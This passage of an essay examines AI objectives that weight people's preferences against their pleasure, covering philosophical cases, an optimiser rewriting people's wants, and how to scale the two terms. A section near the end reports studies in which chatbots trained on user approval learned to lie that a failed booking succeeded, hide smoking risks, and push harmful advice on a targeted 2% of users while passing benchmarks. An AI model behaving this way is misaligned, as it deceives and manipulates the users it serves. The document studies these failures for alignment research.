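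People can also like things without wanting them enough. Someone may love every hour she spends writing and never finish her novel, because she can't make herself sit down and start. An optimiser that relied on urges or behaviour would leave the novel unfinished. (Plenty of people also keep using products that they don't enjoy, with no drug involved.)

### Wanting to be badly off

The philosopher Richard Kraut imagined a man who once did something terrible. To punish himself, the man gives up a career he loves for a job he finds boring, exhausting and pointless. He wants to be badly off because he thinks he deserves it, not because it would help anyone, and he gets what he wants.

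The self-punisher does not crave the job and has no illusions about it. His considered judgement is that he should suffer, so reading "preference" as considered judgement would save the addict but make the self-punisher miserable. If w is the strength of his wish to feel better, he has judged it too small to outweigh his guilt.

His wish for his life to go badly can also make Up impossible to calculate. Suppose a life goes badly when its total of satisfied and frustrated wants is below zero. Suppose also that his other wants total −1, and that this wish adds 2 if it comes true and subtracts 2 if it doesn't. If his life is going badly, the wish comes true and his total rises to +1, so his life is going well. But if it is going well, the wish fails and his total falls to −3, so it is going badly. The philosopher Ben Bradley has explored paradoxes of this kind. The contradiction disappears if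 being badly off simply means feeling bad, because how he feels is a separate fact from whether he gets what he wants. But the optimiser can then easily raise Up by making him suffer.

A defender of the preference view can answer that the man wants punishment for the sake of justice, not for his own sake, and that only desires about one's own life and interests should count towards one's welfare. That seems plausible in his case, but the same rule would exclude much of what people care about most. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a benefactor who can either send him on a luxury cruise or raise the chance that humanity one day creates a utopia by 5%, though he will never see it. He asks for the utopia, and says he would be extremely annoyed to receive the cruise for his own sake.

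### A pig that wants to be tortured

Tomasik imagines a pig that, unlike the self-punisher, has no reason for wanting to suffer, only a single overriding desire to be brutally tortured. The torture is agony and gives it no great pleasure. Its choices, its felt desire and, if a pig can form one, its considered judgement all favour torture. The pig knows from experience what torture is like, and its desire only grows stronger as the torture goes on, so more information would not change what it wants.

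No real animal is quite like this, but neuroscientists have come close to producing one. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) used laser light to stimulate neurons in the amygdala, a part of the brain that helps give things motivational significance. When they did this as rats encountered a rod that delivered painful shocks, the rats kept going back to shock themselves. When they paired the stimulation with sugar, the rats pursued only sugar and ignored cocaine, and pairing it with cocaine had the reverse effect.

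Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, found that stimulating just one type of neuron in this region was enough. Over three days, the stimulated rats averaged about 14 shocks a session, while rats whose neurons did not respond to the laser averaged fewer than two. The stimulated rats also climbed over a barrier to reach the rod, and got a shock after 10 to 12 of their crossings in a twenty-minute session. About 40% of the stimulated rats would not work for the laser by itself, yet they were nearly as attracted to the rod as the others, which suggests that the rats were not putting up with the shocks just because they enjoyed the laser.

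Unlike the pig's desire, the rats' desire depended on outside interference. When Nguyen and Berridge turned the laser off, shocks fell to about 15% of their earlier level in one group and 22% in another, then rose again when the laser came back on. A defender of preferences can reasonably say that the desire was never really the rats' own. An optimiser might alter people's desires too, but that is a separate danger. The experiments do make the pig less fanciful, because they show that an animal can pursue something that only hurts it, but they don't show that an animal could have such a desire permanently and without interference.

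Tomasik questions whether the pig's behaviour reveals what it prefers. He imagines an artificial mind in which a fault flips the sign of the emotional centre's output on its way to the centre that controls action. Anyone who looked only at the mind's behaviour would conclude that it wants to suffer. Tomasik compares this to a rigged election and would give most weight to the parts of the mind that feel the pain, which is the idea behind his hybrid view. Pain also doesn't seem very bad to him in pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain without finding it unpleasant. This suggests that wanting pain to stop is part of what makes it suffering. If so, a pig in agony must have at least a low-level wish for it to end. That wish would then count in Up, but the desire for torture is stipulated to be stronger, so the torture continues at q = 1.

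### Repairing the preferences

The usual repair is to count idealised preferences instead of actual ones. This works well for the addict, who often wants to quit already. It probably works for the depressed man too, if hopelessness has given him false beliefs about what treatment could do. Tomasik suspects that idealisation would remove most preferences that look perverse. The self-punisher is a harder case, because he may know that his suffering helps nobody and still think he deserves it. Tomasik stipulated that the pig's preference is not a mistake, so there may be nothing to correct.

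Idealisation is also a problem because it can give more than one answer. Tomasik finds it troubling that different procedures may produce very different preferences from the same person, but would still rather choose a plausible procedure than do without one. Steiner, a commenter on Armstrong's post, made a similar point about Up. Many functions could generalise a person's behaviour equally well to situations he has never faced, and it would be similarly valid to treat any of them as his preferences.

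If a procedure gave the depressed man all the facts and let him reflect in his present mood, he might conclude that cheerful people are fooling themselves. If it first lifted his mood so that he could think clearly, he might ask for treatment. The designer has to decide whether his low mood is part of who he is or clouds his judgement, and his past behaviour may not settle it. A designer who lifts his mood first *because* the man will end up happier has already given some weight to pleasure.

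Another repair is to count second-order preferences, which are preferences about what one wants. Tomasik relies on them in the case of addicts, who usually wish they did not have their cravings. He concedes that an addict without that wish would be in the same position as the pig. But second-order preferences can be harsher than the desires they are about. The self-punisher approves of his wish to suffer and would be ashamed to lose it. A woman who grew up believing that dancing is sinful may love to dance and wish she didn't. An optimiser that followed her second-order preference would stop her from dancing.

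Tomasik answers the problem of reckless choices differently, by also counting the preferences of a person's future selves. This helps only if the person will come to regret the choice.

Chris Heathwood, a philosopher who defends the desire theory, restricts which desires count. In one sense, people want whatever they are disposed to bring about, including a dentist's appointment they dread. In another sense, they want only what they find appealing or look forward to. Heathwood holds that only satisfying wants of the second kind makes a life go better. The self-punisher doesn't find his job appealing, so on this view getting it does him no good. The pig's desire, as Tomasik describes it, involves no feeling, so Heathwood can exclude it too.

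Cravings are a harder test for Heathwood. The rod attracted the rats in every observable way, and drug cues capture an addict's attention. If that sort of pull is enough, cravings count in full. If attraction also requires that the thing seem pleasant or good, many cravings don't count, but Up becomes much closer to Uh. The two still differ, because the father is attracted by the prospect of his daughter being alive, and forged letters cannot give him that. The restriction is also a problem for people who act mostly from duty or calculation. Tomasik mentions Mr. Spock, who lacks many ordinary emotions but still has preferences about how the world should be. On the attraction reading, very few of Spock's preferences might count.

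Perhaps none of these repairs matters much for most people, because most people strongly prefer not to suffer. In Millgram and colleagues' study, students without depression rated their wish for happiness at 6.8 out of 7. Tomasik guesses that his own selfish preferences agree with what would make him feel best about 90% of the time. He also discusses people who say they would not accept even one second of torture in return for eternal bliss. He would treat such a preference as extremely strong but finite, so that one person's refusal could not outweigh everything that everyone else wants. With preferences like these in Up, an optimiser at q = 1 would rarely have a reason to make anyone miserable. But this protection is weakest for the people who most need it, because an optimiser that follows each person's preferences also follows those of the self-punisher, however unusual he is.

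### Is pleasure already in the preferences?

A commenter called Veedrac asked Armstrong in what sense preferences are a person's own if satisfying them would be a disaster. Veedrac suspected that Armstrong was worried about a different problem, extrapolating preferences to unfamiliar situations.

Armstrong replies that he had the naive preference view in mind. This is a good answer for the depressed man and the addict, either of whom might call the results of his own choices a disaster. But Armstrong concedes a lot to Veedrac here, because a better reading of their preferences would remove the disaster without a pleasure term. The self-punisher is a different case, because he thinks his life is just, and only other people are appalled by it. Veedrac's question is therefore decisive only for those who believe that each person has the final say about how well his own life is going.

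Another commenter, Hobson, regarded hedonism as an approximate description of some of his preferences, so he saw no reason for a well-designed AI to include a separate term for pleasure. He thought the AI should just maximise preferences, and that anything else would be strictly worse, though not necessarily by much.

A little algebra shows why this is tempting. Suppose someone's full preferences are Up = V + a·Uh, where V covers everything he cares about other than his own pleasure and a is how much he cares about that pleasure. Assume also that everything is in the same units. Armstrong's formula then becomes:

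U(q) = qV + (qa + 1 − q)Uh

If q is above 0, dividing the objective by q leaves the optimiser's choices unchanged. The weight on V becomes 1, and the weight on pleasure becomes a + (1−q)/q. This exceeds the weight the person himself gives pleasure by about 0.05 at q = 95%, 1 at 50% and 19 at 5%. If Up already contains the right value of a, then for every q below 1 the optimiser gives his pleasure more weight than he does.

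The argument assumes that the optimiser knows a. In practice the optimiser would have to infer a, and the experiments on depression suggest that if it learned from choices, its estimate would sometimes be too low. If someone's true a is 0.5 but his behaviour suggests 0.3, a q of about 83% makes up the shortfall of 0.2. Nobody would know the shortfall in advance, and the extra term makes things worse for a person whose behaviour exaggerates his interest in pleasure. But if underestimating a, which errs towards misery, is more common or more serious than overestimating it, adding some weight on pleasure is a sensible precaution, and even Hobson could accept it on those grounds.

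Steiner's point is harder for Hobson to accommodate. If several functions qualify equally well as a person's preferences, each may have its own value of a, and an instruction to maximise preferences doesn't specify which function to use.

### Preferences that seem worthless

Someone might also want a pleasure term because some preferences don't seem worth satisfying for their own sake. Carlsmith has mixed feelings about this. He imagines a man who desperately wants a faraway box to contain an even number of tennis balls, though he will never find out if it does. Carlsmith would happily add a ball. He would also make a few paperclips for a robot that cared passionately about them. Giving people pleasure when they would rather have something else seems to him like imposing one's will on the people one is trying to help.

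His generosity ends when it would require serious sacrifices. He would not give up saving lives and preventing suffering to build paperclip factories, however many distant robots wanted them. In his worst case, a great many sadists scattered across the universe want there to be suffering in a particular patch of desert that they will never see. If the victim's wish not to suffer has strength 1,000 and each sadist's wish has strength 1, the suffering increases Up once there are 1,001 sadists.

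Because the sadists never find out, they get no pleasure from the torture, and the only change in Uh is the victim's loss. If that loss is also 1,000 in the same units, then at q = 50% it takes more than 2,000 sadists to outweigh the victim. So a pleasure term gives the victim more protection, but with enough sadists the optimiser will still torture him. Carlsmith concludes that he is not a preference utilitarian, and that people who want to help others must to some extent use their own idea of what is good for those others.

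How much a pleasure term adds therefore depends on how Up defines preferences. It adds most if Up is based on choices or cravings, because nothing else in the objective reliably measures how bad the depressed man or the addict feels. If Up is based on idealised preferences, the term mainly guards against mistakes and helps choose between equally defensible idealisations. It adds least if Up counts only wants that involve attraction, though people can still be attracted to things that make them unhappy. If Up is based on considered judgement, the term helps people like the self-punisher, but against their will, so anyone who thinks he is entitled to his punishment should leave the term out of the objective for him.

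## Changing the person instead of the world

The addict and the self-punisher already have their wants, and the difficulty is deciding which of them to count. But a capable optimiser can also leave the world much as it is and change the person, so that she wants and enjoys whatever is easiest to supply. Adjusting q does not prevent this, because a person altered in this way can score well on both the preference and hedonic terms.

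### The button sorter

Suppose a woman wants to see more of her sister, restore an old boat and feel less tired. An optimiser that pursues all three goals only partly succeeds, because her sister is busy and the boat leaks. She scores Up = 0.7 for preference satisfaction and Uh = 0.6 for hedonic welfare, where 1 is the maximum. Alternatively, the optimiser could alter her brain so that she wants only to sort buttons by colour and loves every minute of it. Buttons cost almost nothing, so if her new preferences count, she scores 1 on both terms.

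Serving her: U(q) = 0.7q + 0.6(1−q) = 0.6 + 0.1q

Altering her: U(q) = q + (1−q) = 1

Serving her never scores more than 0.7, so altering her scores highest at every weight, including the intermediate weights that Armstrong hoped would avoid the disasters at the extremes.

The natural repair is to anchor the preference term, which means scoring every outcome by the preferences she had before the optimiser changed her. By those preferences the buttons are worthless, her sister goes unvisited and the boat rots. Altering her now scores 0 on preferences and 1 on pleasure, for a total of 1−q. Serving her wins when

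0.6 + 0.1q > 1 − q, or q > 4/11 ≈ 0.36

With Armstrong's 95% weight on preferences, serving her scores 0.695 and altering her scores 0.05. With his 5% weight, altering her scores 0.95 and serving her scores 0.605. He described the 5% world as one where the AI follows people's preferences wherever this doesn't make them unhappy, but once alteration is possible, following this woman's preferences always makes her less happy than she could be. Mixing the two objectives therefore protects her from alteration only if her preferences are anchored and their weight is above the threshold.

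Without the pleasure term, anchoring would protect her completely, because altering her would score 0 at q = 1. Putting some weight on pleasure is a sensible precaution against misreading people's preferences, but it also gives the optimiser a reason to replace those preferences.

The threshold of 4/11 is also optimistic, because it assumes that altering the woman satisfies none of her original preferences. She wanted to feel less tired, and the button sorter may never be tired, so altering her could satisfy at least that one. If altering her scores s on the preference term, serving her scores higher overall only when q, the weight on preferences, exceeds 0.4/(1.1−s). That threshold is 50% when s is 0.3 and 100% when s is 0.7, at which point no mixture protects her. A compromise that gave her new preferences 70% of the weight within the preference term would have the same effect, and averaging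 her preferences over a lifetime could easily do that if the optimiser altered her at thirty.

### Creating wants in order to satisfy them

Parfit's addictive drug is an example of the same loophole. Giving priority to global preferences rules the drug out only because the drug leaves intact a person's wish not to be an addict. An optimiser could change that wish too, and the button sorter would have a global preference for a long life of sorting buttons.

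The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that wipes out a man's devotion to his marriage, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and leaves him wanting things like mindless work and television. His lifetime satisfaction goes up. Unlike someone in an experience machine, he isn't deceived, because he actually gets what he now wants.

Whether the pill is good for him depends on whether creating a want and then satisfying it benefits a person. Some philosophers think it does, because a satisfied want is good for a person wherever it came from. Their view gets some support from cases like that of parents who teach their child to love the violin. They seem to have given her something valuable, although she had no wish for it beforehand.

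Others hold that we should satisfy the preferences people have but have no reason to create new ones just to satisfy them. Johann Frick, a philosopher who works on the ethics of creating people, compares the matter to promising. If you have made a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but the fact that you could keep a promise is no reason to make one. Similarly, an advertiser who makes people want a gadget and then sells it to them hasn't obviously done them a favour. On this view, Arneson's man gains nothing from his new satisfactions and loses what he cared about, so the pill is bad for him. (A defender can explain the violin by the pleasure the child gets from it, or by her existing wish for an interesting life.)

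On this second view, frustrated wants make a life worse and satisfied ones merely avoid that harm. The view justifies anchoring, but it also implies that a person who wants nothing is as well off as anyone can be. An optimiser could then raise its score by erasing any want that was hard to satisfy. To prevent this, the objective has to count erasing a want as frustrating it. But then a woman who lost interest at age nine in becoming an astronaut would count as having a frustrated want for the rest of her life, unless the objective can distinguish wants that people outgrow from wants that someone removes.

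### Preferences shaped by hardship

People's wants also shrink to fit their circumstances without any help from an AI. Philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. Jon Elster, who made the idea well known in the 1980s, used Aesop's fox as his central example. The fox can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished the fox, whose preference changes without its choosing or noticing, from a Stoic, say, who deliberately trains himself to want less.

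The economist Amartya Sen saw a more serious version of this problem in lasting poverty. People with no hope of improvement may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what they cannot have, so they can look fairly well off by either of Armstrong's terms. Martha Nussbaum described women in India who had come to accept a violent husband or lower pay as a woman's lot. Sen and Nussbaum concluded that we should look at what people are able to do and be, as well as how satisfied they are. *Constructive Alignment* cites feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care, risk, obedience and standing up for themselves.

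Adaptive preferences are a good reason not to count the button sorter's contentment as proof that she is doing well, but they are also a reason to distrust the preferences an anchor would protect. Suppose a woman never had the chance to learn to read and says she has no use for reading. An optimiser anchored to that preference gains nothing on Up by teaching her, and it may lose something if lessons make her want a career she can't have. Idealised preferences help if she would want to read once she understood what reading offers. But understanding that may take years of schooling, which would also change her in other ways.

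### The costs of anchoring

Education, love and recovery from depression can all change what people want. A student who enrols to get a better job may end up caring about the subject for its own sake. Someone who falls in love may rearrange her life around a person she hadn't heard of a year earlier. A depressed man who turned down every invitation may, once he recovers, be glad of the friends he tried to avoid. An optimiser that judged outcomes by these people's original preferences would count much of this as failure.

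Some changes in people's preferences are predictable. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that adolescents care especially about novelty and social approval, while older adults care more about emotional stability and meaningful relationships. It would be absurd to hold a seventy-year-old to the preferences she had at sixteen. An early fetus has no preferences to violate, but its later welfare can still be harmed. In *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, Kaufman imagined a society where pregnant women drink heavily and say that the baby doesn't care. He thought it wrong to ignore the suffering of the child the fetus would become.

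Yet Kaufman specified in a footnote that he meant current preferences, because a person forced into wireheading may afterwards have an even stronger preference for the stimulation to continue. Counting such future preferences would justify almost any intervention that made people prefer its results.

A compromise is to update the anchor regularly, perhaps every month. But then an alteration counts against the optimiser only until the next update, and afterwards the altered person's satisfaction with sorting buttons counts in its favour every month. An optimiser that looks ahead would accept the one bad month. If the updates ignored any change the optimiser had caused, they would also ignore the effects of good teaching and therapy.

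It may even be unclear what a person wanted before an AI influenced her. People favour a medical treatment more when doctors describe it by its survival rate than by its death rate, although the two descriptions are equivalent. After choosing between two options, they often value the chosen one more than they did before, especially if they had no firm preference. An AI that asks someone what she wants may therefore help to form the answer it is supposed to record.

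Armstrong's agenda bases its synthesis of a person's preferences on that person at or around a particular time. But he suggested that if the synthesis were safe enough, we might want the AI to manipulate people subtly towards it, because they might rebel if a machine told them what their true preferences were. A commenter objected that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and rebel more.

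### Reward functions that an AI can influence

Several of these difficulties reappear in a formal model. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, started from the standard model of an AI's decisions, in which actions change the state of the world and a fixed reward function scores the results. They let the reward function depend on θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. Its total score over a series of steps is then

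U = Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t and aₜ is the AI's action. The designer has to decide whose evaluation to use at each step, which means choosing a θ.

In their main example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob rates this at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterwards. If the AI scores each exposure by Bob's rating at the time, the first brings the total to −100, the second returns it to zero, and the third makes it positive.

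Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can have only two reward functions and can't return to the first. If influencing the person raises the long-run average reward per step, an AI that maximises moment-to-moment reward will influence them, provided it plans far enough ahead. For example, at q = 50%, the button sorter scores 1 per step and the original woman 0.65, so an alteration that loses 10 points once would make up the loss in 29 steps.

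Making the AI short-sighted removes some of these incentives but not all. A system that looks only one step ahead is still rewarded for clickbait and doesn't account for the loss of trust that follows. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which gives a different answer to the question of whose evaluation counts.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
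|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Even one step is enough to make converting Bob worthwhile |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It locks in old preferences and can still lead to harmful influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have developed without the AI | It gives up on helping her preferences improve further, and some bad influence remains |
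| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must leave the course of her preferences unchanged | It often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One evaluation that the designer considers correct | The designer has to find it, and maximising it can push the person away from it |
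| ParetoUD | Every evaluation the person could come to have | Often only inaction passes |

Initial reward is the anchored version of Up, and one of their examples shows that anchoring can itself give the AI a reason to change someone. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one, he would hate it and rate each step of his new life at −10. Anchored to his original ambition, the AI encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, however miserable he is. A pleasure term would help Derek, but it harms the woman with the boat. A designer who doesn't know which case is more common can't tell from the formula alone whether to raise or lower q.

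ParetoUD is meant to avoid choosing among a person's possible selves. It allows a plan only if every reward function the person could come to have rates the plan at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those plans, it looks for one that can't be improved for one reward function without making it worse for another. Bob as he is would rather the AI did nothing than convert him, so conversion fails the test. But the rule gives a veto to every self the AI could create. If the button sorter would hate to see resources go on boats, the AI can't help the woman restore hers, even if it never alters her. *Constructive Alignment* criticises the rule for recommending inaction too often, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

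They also point out that changing the story can change our verdict while the mathematics stays the same. Suppose Bob hates opera but would love it if he heard enough of it. The numbers could be identical to those in the conspiracy example, yet many people would think he had gained something. Any difference must lie in facts the model leaves out, such as whether the AI deceived him. This seems to me the strongest reason to doubt that a better rule for choosing θ could solve the problem on its own.

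Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a definitive answer, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

Later work has tried to limit influence instead of ruling it out. *Constructive Alignment* treats some influence as unavoidable and often good, as in education and public health. It lets the AI pursue an estimate of the person's well-being only along paths that stay within set limits. One limit caps the total conflict over time between her urges, goals, commitments and values. Another caps how much she would regret the path, judged by the preferences she has at the end. The button sorter's path could meet both limits, since all her preferences agree and she regrets nothing. The proposal's other requirements, on manipulation, accurate beliefs and empowerment, would have to protect her, and someone would still have to decide how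 much influence is too much.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from individuals to populations, whose values shift between generations or when conditions change suddenly. An assistant that adapts to a user's current preferences can fall behind changes in society as well as in the user.

### Models that learned to influence users

Today's language models can't rewire anyone's brain, but training them on users' approval can reward them for influencing users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from users simulated by other language models. The chatbot had already had safety training and behaved well in most of the test situations.

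In one situation, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. This experiment is the closest to the button example, because the chatbot gained approval by changing what people chose to do. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

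They also tested what happens when only 2% of users reward bad advice. In simulated therapy conversations, these users gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged things like drug use or violence. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, it scored no worse than before training.

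Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some situations. It stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. The experiments show that this kind of training can teach manipulation, but conversations lasted only one or two turns and no real person's preferences changed.

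Meta has tested a weighted objective on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. They varied only the weight on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Compared with a weight of 0, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. A weight of 0.3 raised Love reactions by 28% and lowered helpfulness by 16%.

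The chatbots became more cheerful and also said goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of such messages rose from 0.72% to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher one, where the chatbot sometimes said goodbye over and over for no reason. Han and colleagues found no repeated goodbyes at the lower weight, so the choice of weight mattered. But their results concern what prompts users to click on a heart, and clicking one doesn't necessarily mean that a user's preferences have changed.

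Models can also become more persuasive at the expense of honesty. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% under one training method, while Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Every other kind of harmful content they measured increased in both models. Real people shown pairs of Llama's sales pitches preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This modest gain suggests that what persuades simulated audiences can also persuade people.

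Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three received more thumbs-up than the baseline.

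Sharma and colleagues note that this may partly reflect a real wish to defer to the AI. They can't tell from their data whether training on approval caused the behaviour, but further training on the same ratings could reinforce it. Some users who sent messages the AI had written for them later regretted it, and one said "it wasn't me". They could object because they still had their old values to judge by, whereas the button sorter would not.

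## Putting pleasure and preference on one scale

The woman with the leaking boat scored 0.7 for preference satisfaction and 0.6 for pleasure, each out of a maximum of 1. Giving both terms the same maximum was a choice of units, and every threshold for q in her story depends on it. Measuring her pleasure out of 2 instead would double its contribution to the objective without changing how she feels.

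In general, if someone multiplies Uh by k and leaves Up alone, an optimiser with the weight q behaves as it would have done in the old units with the weight

q′ = q / (q + k(1−q))

Doubling Uh turns a weight of 50% into 33%. Multiplying it by 361 turns Armstrong's 95% into his 5%, so a change of units alone could carry the optimiser from one end of his acceptable range to the other. (Adding a constant to either term changes nothing, because it raises the score of every outcome equally.)

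Economists had the same difficulty comparing people. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of Alice, choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, choosing between beer and vodka. The unit of each person's utility function is arbitrary, so the two functions can't show whether Alice cares more about her choice than Bob does about his. The problem also arises for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to know how much is at stake on each. When a commenter asked Armstrong how he would standardise Up and Uh, he pointed to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, his earlier post about his work on moral theories with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill.

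### Rules for setting the units

The rules in that post all follow one recipe. List the outcomes the optimiser could bring about, compute some statistic of each utility function across the list, and divide each function by its own statistic. The main ones are:

Min-max: U ÷ (max U − min U)

Mean-max: U ÷ (max U − mean U)

Variance: U ÷ (standard deviation of U)

Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* explains min-max and mean-max in terms of what an advocate would pay to control a decision. Suppose one advocate cares only about a person's pleasure and another cares only about her preferences. Under min-max, both would pay the same amount to take the decision away from an enemy who wanted the outcome that advocate considers worst. Under mean-max, both would pay the same amount to take it away from someone who chose at random. This explanation doesn't apply to variance, which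 equalises the typical distance between an outcome's score and the average score.

Armstrong and his collaborators found no rule that was best in every way. Min-max is the crudest but has the best formal properties. For instance, it gives the same result if someone lists an outcome twice. The other rules don't, so an AI could change the weight of pleasure by listing "restore the boat and paint it blue" and "restore the boat and paint it red" as separate outcomes, even if nobody cared about the colour. Armstrong still found mean-max the most appealing, because an agent's job is to get from a random outcome to the best one, and he saw no clear reason for the worst possible outcome to matter. *Statistical normalization methods* tentatively favours variance. It starts from the principle of "equal say", which means that two theories a person finds equally likely should have equal influence over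 her decisions. The paper makes this principle precise in two ways, and variance is the only rule that follows from reasonable assumptions on both.

Someone also has to decide which outcomes go on the list. A *narrow* list contains only the options in the decision at hand. It is easy to compile but gives strange results. Suppose one option is slightly better for a person's preferences and the other is far better for how she feels. Min-max stretches both gaps to the same size, so any q above 50% selects the option she prefers, even if she barely prefers it and it would be agony. A *broad* list covers every decision the agent might face, so a particular decision can matter a lot to one term and little to the other. The paper favours broad lists partly for this reason, but acknowledges that they are much harder to use. For a powerful optimiser, a broad list would run from the worst torture it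 could inflict to the greatest bliss it could induce.

### A spike of pain

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised a problem with such lists in a comment on the post where Armstrong published the formula. People can suffer much more intensely than they can enjoy themselves, so the scale of feeling extends much further below neutral than above it. If a rule rescales feeling to run from 0 to 1, severe pain takes up most of the range, and the difference between a pleasant life and a slightly unpleasant one becomes tiny. If the preference scale isn't similarly lopsided, the optimiser will keep giving up good moods for modest gains in preference satisfaction. Wentworth thought people could end up constantly but mildly unhappy.

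Suppose that feeling runs from −100 to +10, with 0 as neutral, and preference satisfaction from −10 to +10. The optimiser has to choose between two lives:

Option A: feeling −2, preferences +9

Option B: feeling +5, preferences +5

A is better by 4 points on preferences and worse by 7 points on feeling. Min-max divides the 4 by 20, which gives 0.2, and the 7 by 110, which gives about 0.064. So A wins when

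0.2q > 0.064(1−q), or q > 0.24

Another rule sets each scale by the distance from neutral to the best value, which is 10 points for both. The gain is then 0.4 and the loss 0.7, so A scores higher only when q is above 0.64. Two designers who set q at 50% could both truthfully say that they had weighted pleasure and preferences equally, but the one who used min-max would give people a life of constant mild unhappiness, and the one who measured from neutral would give them a pleasant life.

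Applying mean-max and variance also requires knowing how the outcomes on the list are distributed. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is agony at −100, the others average 0 with a standard deviation of 3, and preference scores are spread evenly over their range.

| Rule | What it treats as equal | A wins when q is above |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | The distance from worst to best | 0.24 |
| Variance | The typical distance from the average | 0.49 |
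| Mean-max | The distance from average to best | 0.61 |
| Neutral to best | The distance from neutral to best | 0.64 |

Mean-max does well here only because agony is rare. If feelings were spread evenly from −100 to +10, its threshold would fall to 0.24 too. Wentworth also pointed out that mean-max has the same weakness at the other end of the scale, where an extreme pleasure would shrink the differences between all the feelings below it.

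About a month after publishing the formula, Armstrong proposed a rule that ignores terrible outcomes that nobody would choose. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, he replaced the random choice in mean-max with a "random dictator". Here, a lottery gives complete control to the preference advocate with probability q and to the pleasure advocate otherwise. The rule divides each utility function by the utility its advocate would expect to lose by entering the lottery instead of taking control. Neither advocate would choose agony at −100, so that outcome doesn't affect the scaling.

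This rule has a fault, which Armstrong called double counting, and with two terms one can work out its size. Let Dp be how much Up falls if the pleasure advocate gets her favourite outcome instead of the preference advocate getting his, and let Dh be the corresponding fall in Uh. The preference advocate loses the lottery with probability 1−q, so he expects to lose (1−q)Dp. The pleasure advocate expects to lose q·Dh. Dividing each term by its expected loss gives

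U = [q/(1−q)]·(Up/Dp) + [(1−q)/q]·(Uh/Dh)

The ratio between the two weights is now the square of q/(1−q). A designer who chose 95%, meaning to weight preferences 19 times as heavily as pleasure, would weight them 361 times as heavily. The fault disappears at 50%. Armstrong wasn't sure how much of a problem the fault was.

### Is a rough scale good enough?

Armstrong suggested that one could also ask people to rank the intensity of their preferences against the intensity of their enjoyments. He wrote that the method, whichever was used, didn't have to be particularly good, as long as it gave "non-crazy results". This persuaded the commenter who had asked about units. He had mostly dismissed the earlier work on normalisation as a hack job, but thought it more useful if Armstrong only wanted rough results.

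The reply is stronger than it looks. If Armstrong is right that every weight from 5% to 95% is acceptable, a designer who aims for 50% can get the exchange rate between pleasure and preferences wrong by a factor of 19 in either direction and still end up within the range. In Wentworth's case, min-max and the neutral-to-best rule differ by a factor of only 5.5. Wentworth himself agreed that constant mild unhappiness, with people's preferences largely satisfied, would be far better than many other outcomes. His complaint was that it still didn't seem very good, and Armstrong's notion of adequacy allows for that. (Someone who has to live at −2 when +5 was available may find "adequate" a generous word.)

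But this tolerance depends on feelings staying within roughly the human range. Suppose the optimiser learns to stimulate the brain so that a person feels +1,000 instead of at most +10, and that this bliss scores −10 on her preferences. If the designer has already fixed the units by the old distance from neutral to best, the bliss scores 100 on pleasure and −1 on preferences. It then beats both A and B whenever q is below about 98%, so the optimiser would stimulate her brain even at Armstrong's 95%. If the designer instead recalculates the units after the discovery, ordinary feelings count for a hundredth of what they did before, and the optimiser picks A over B whenever q is above about 2%.

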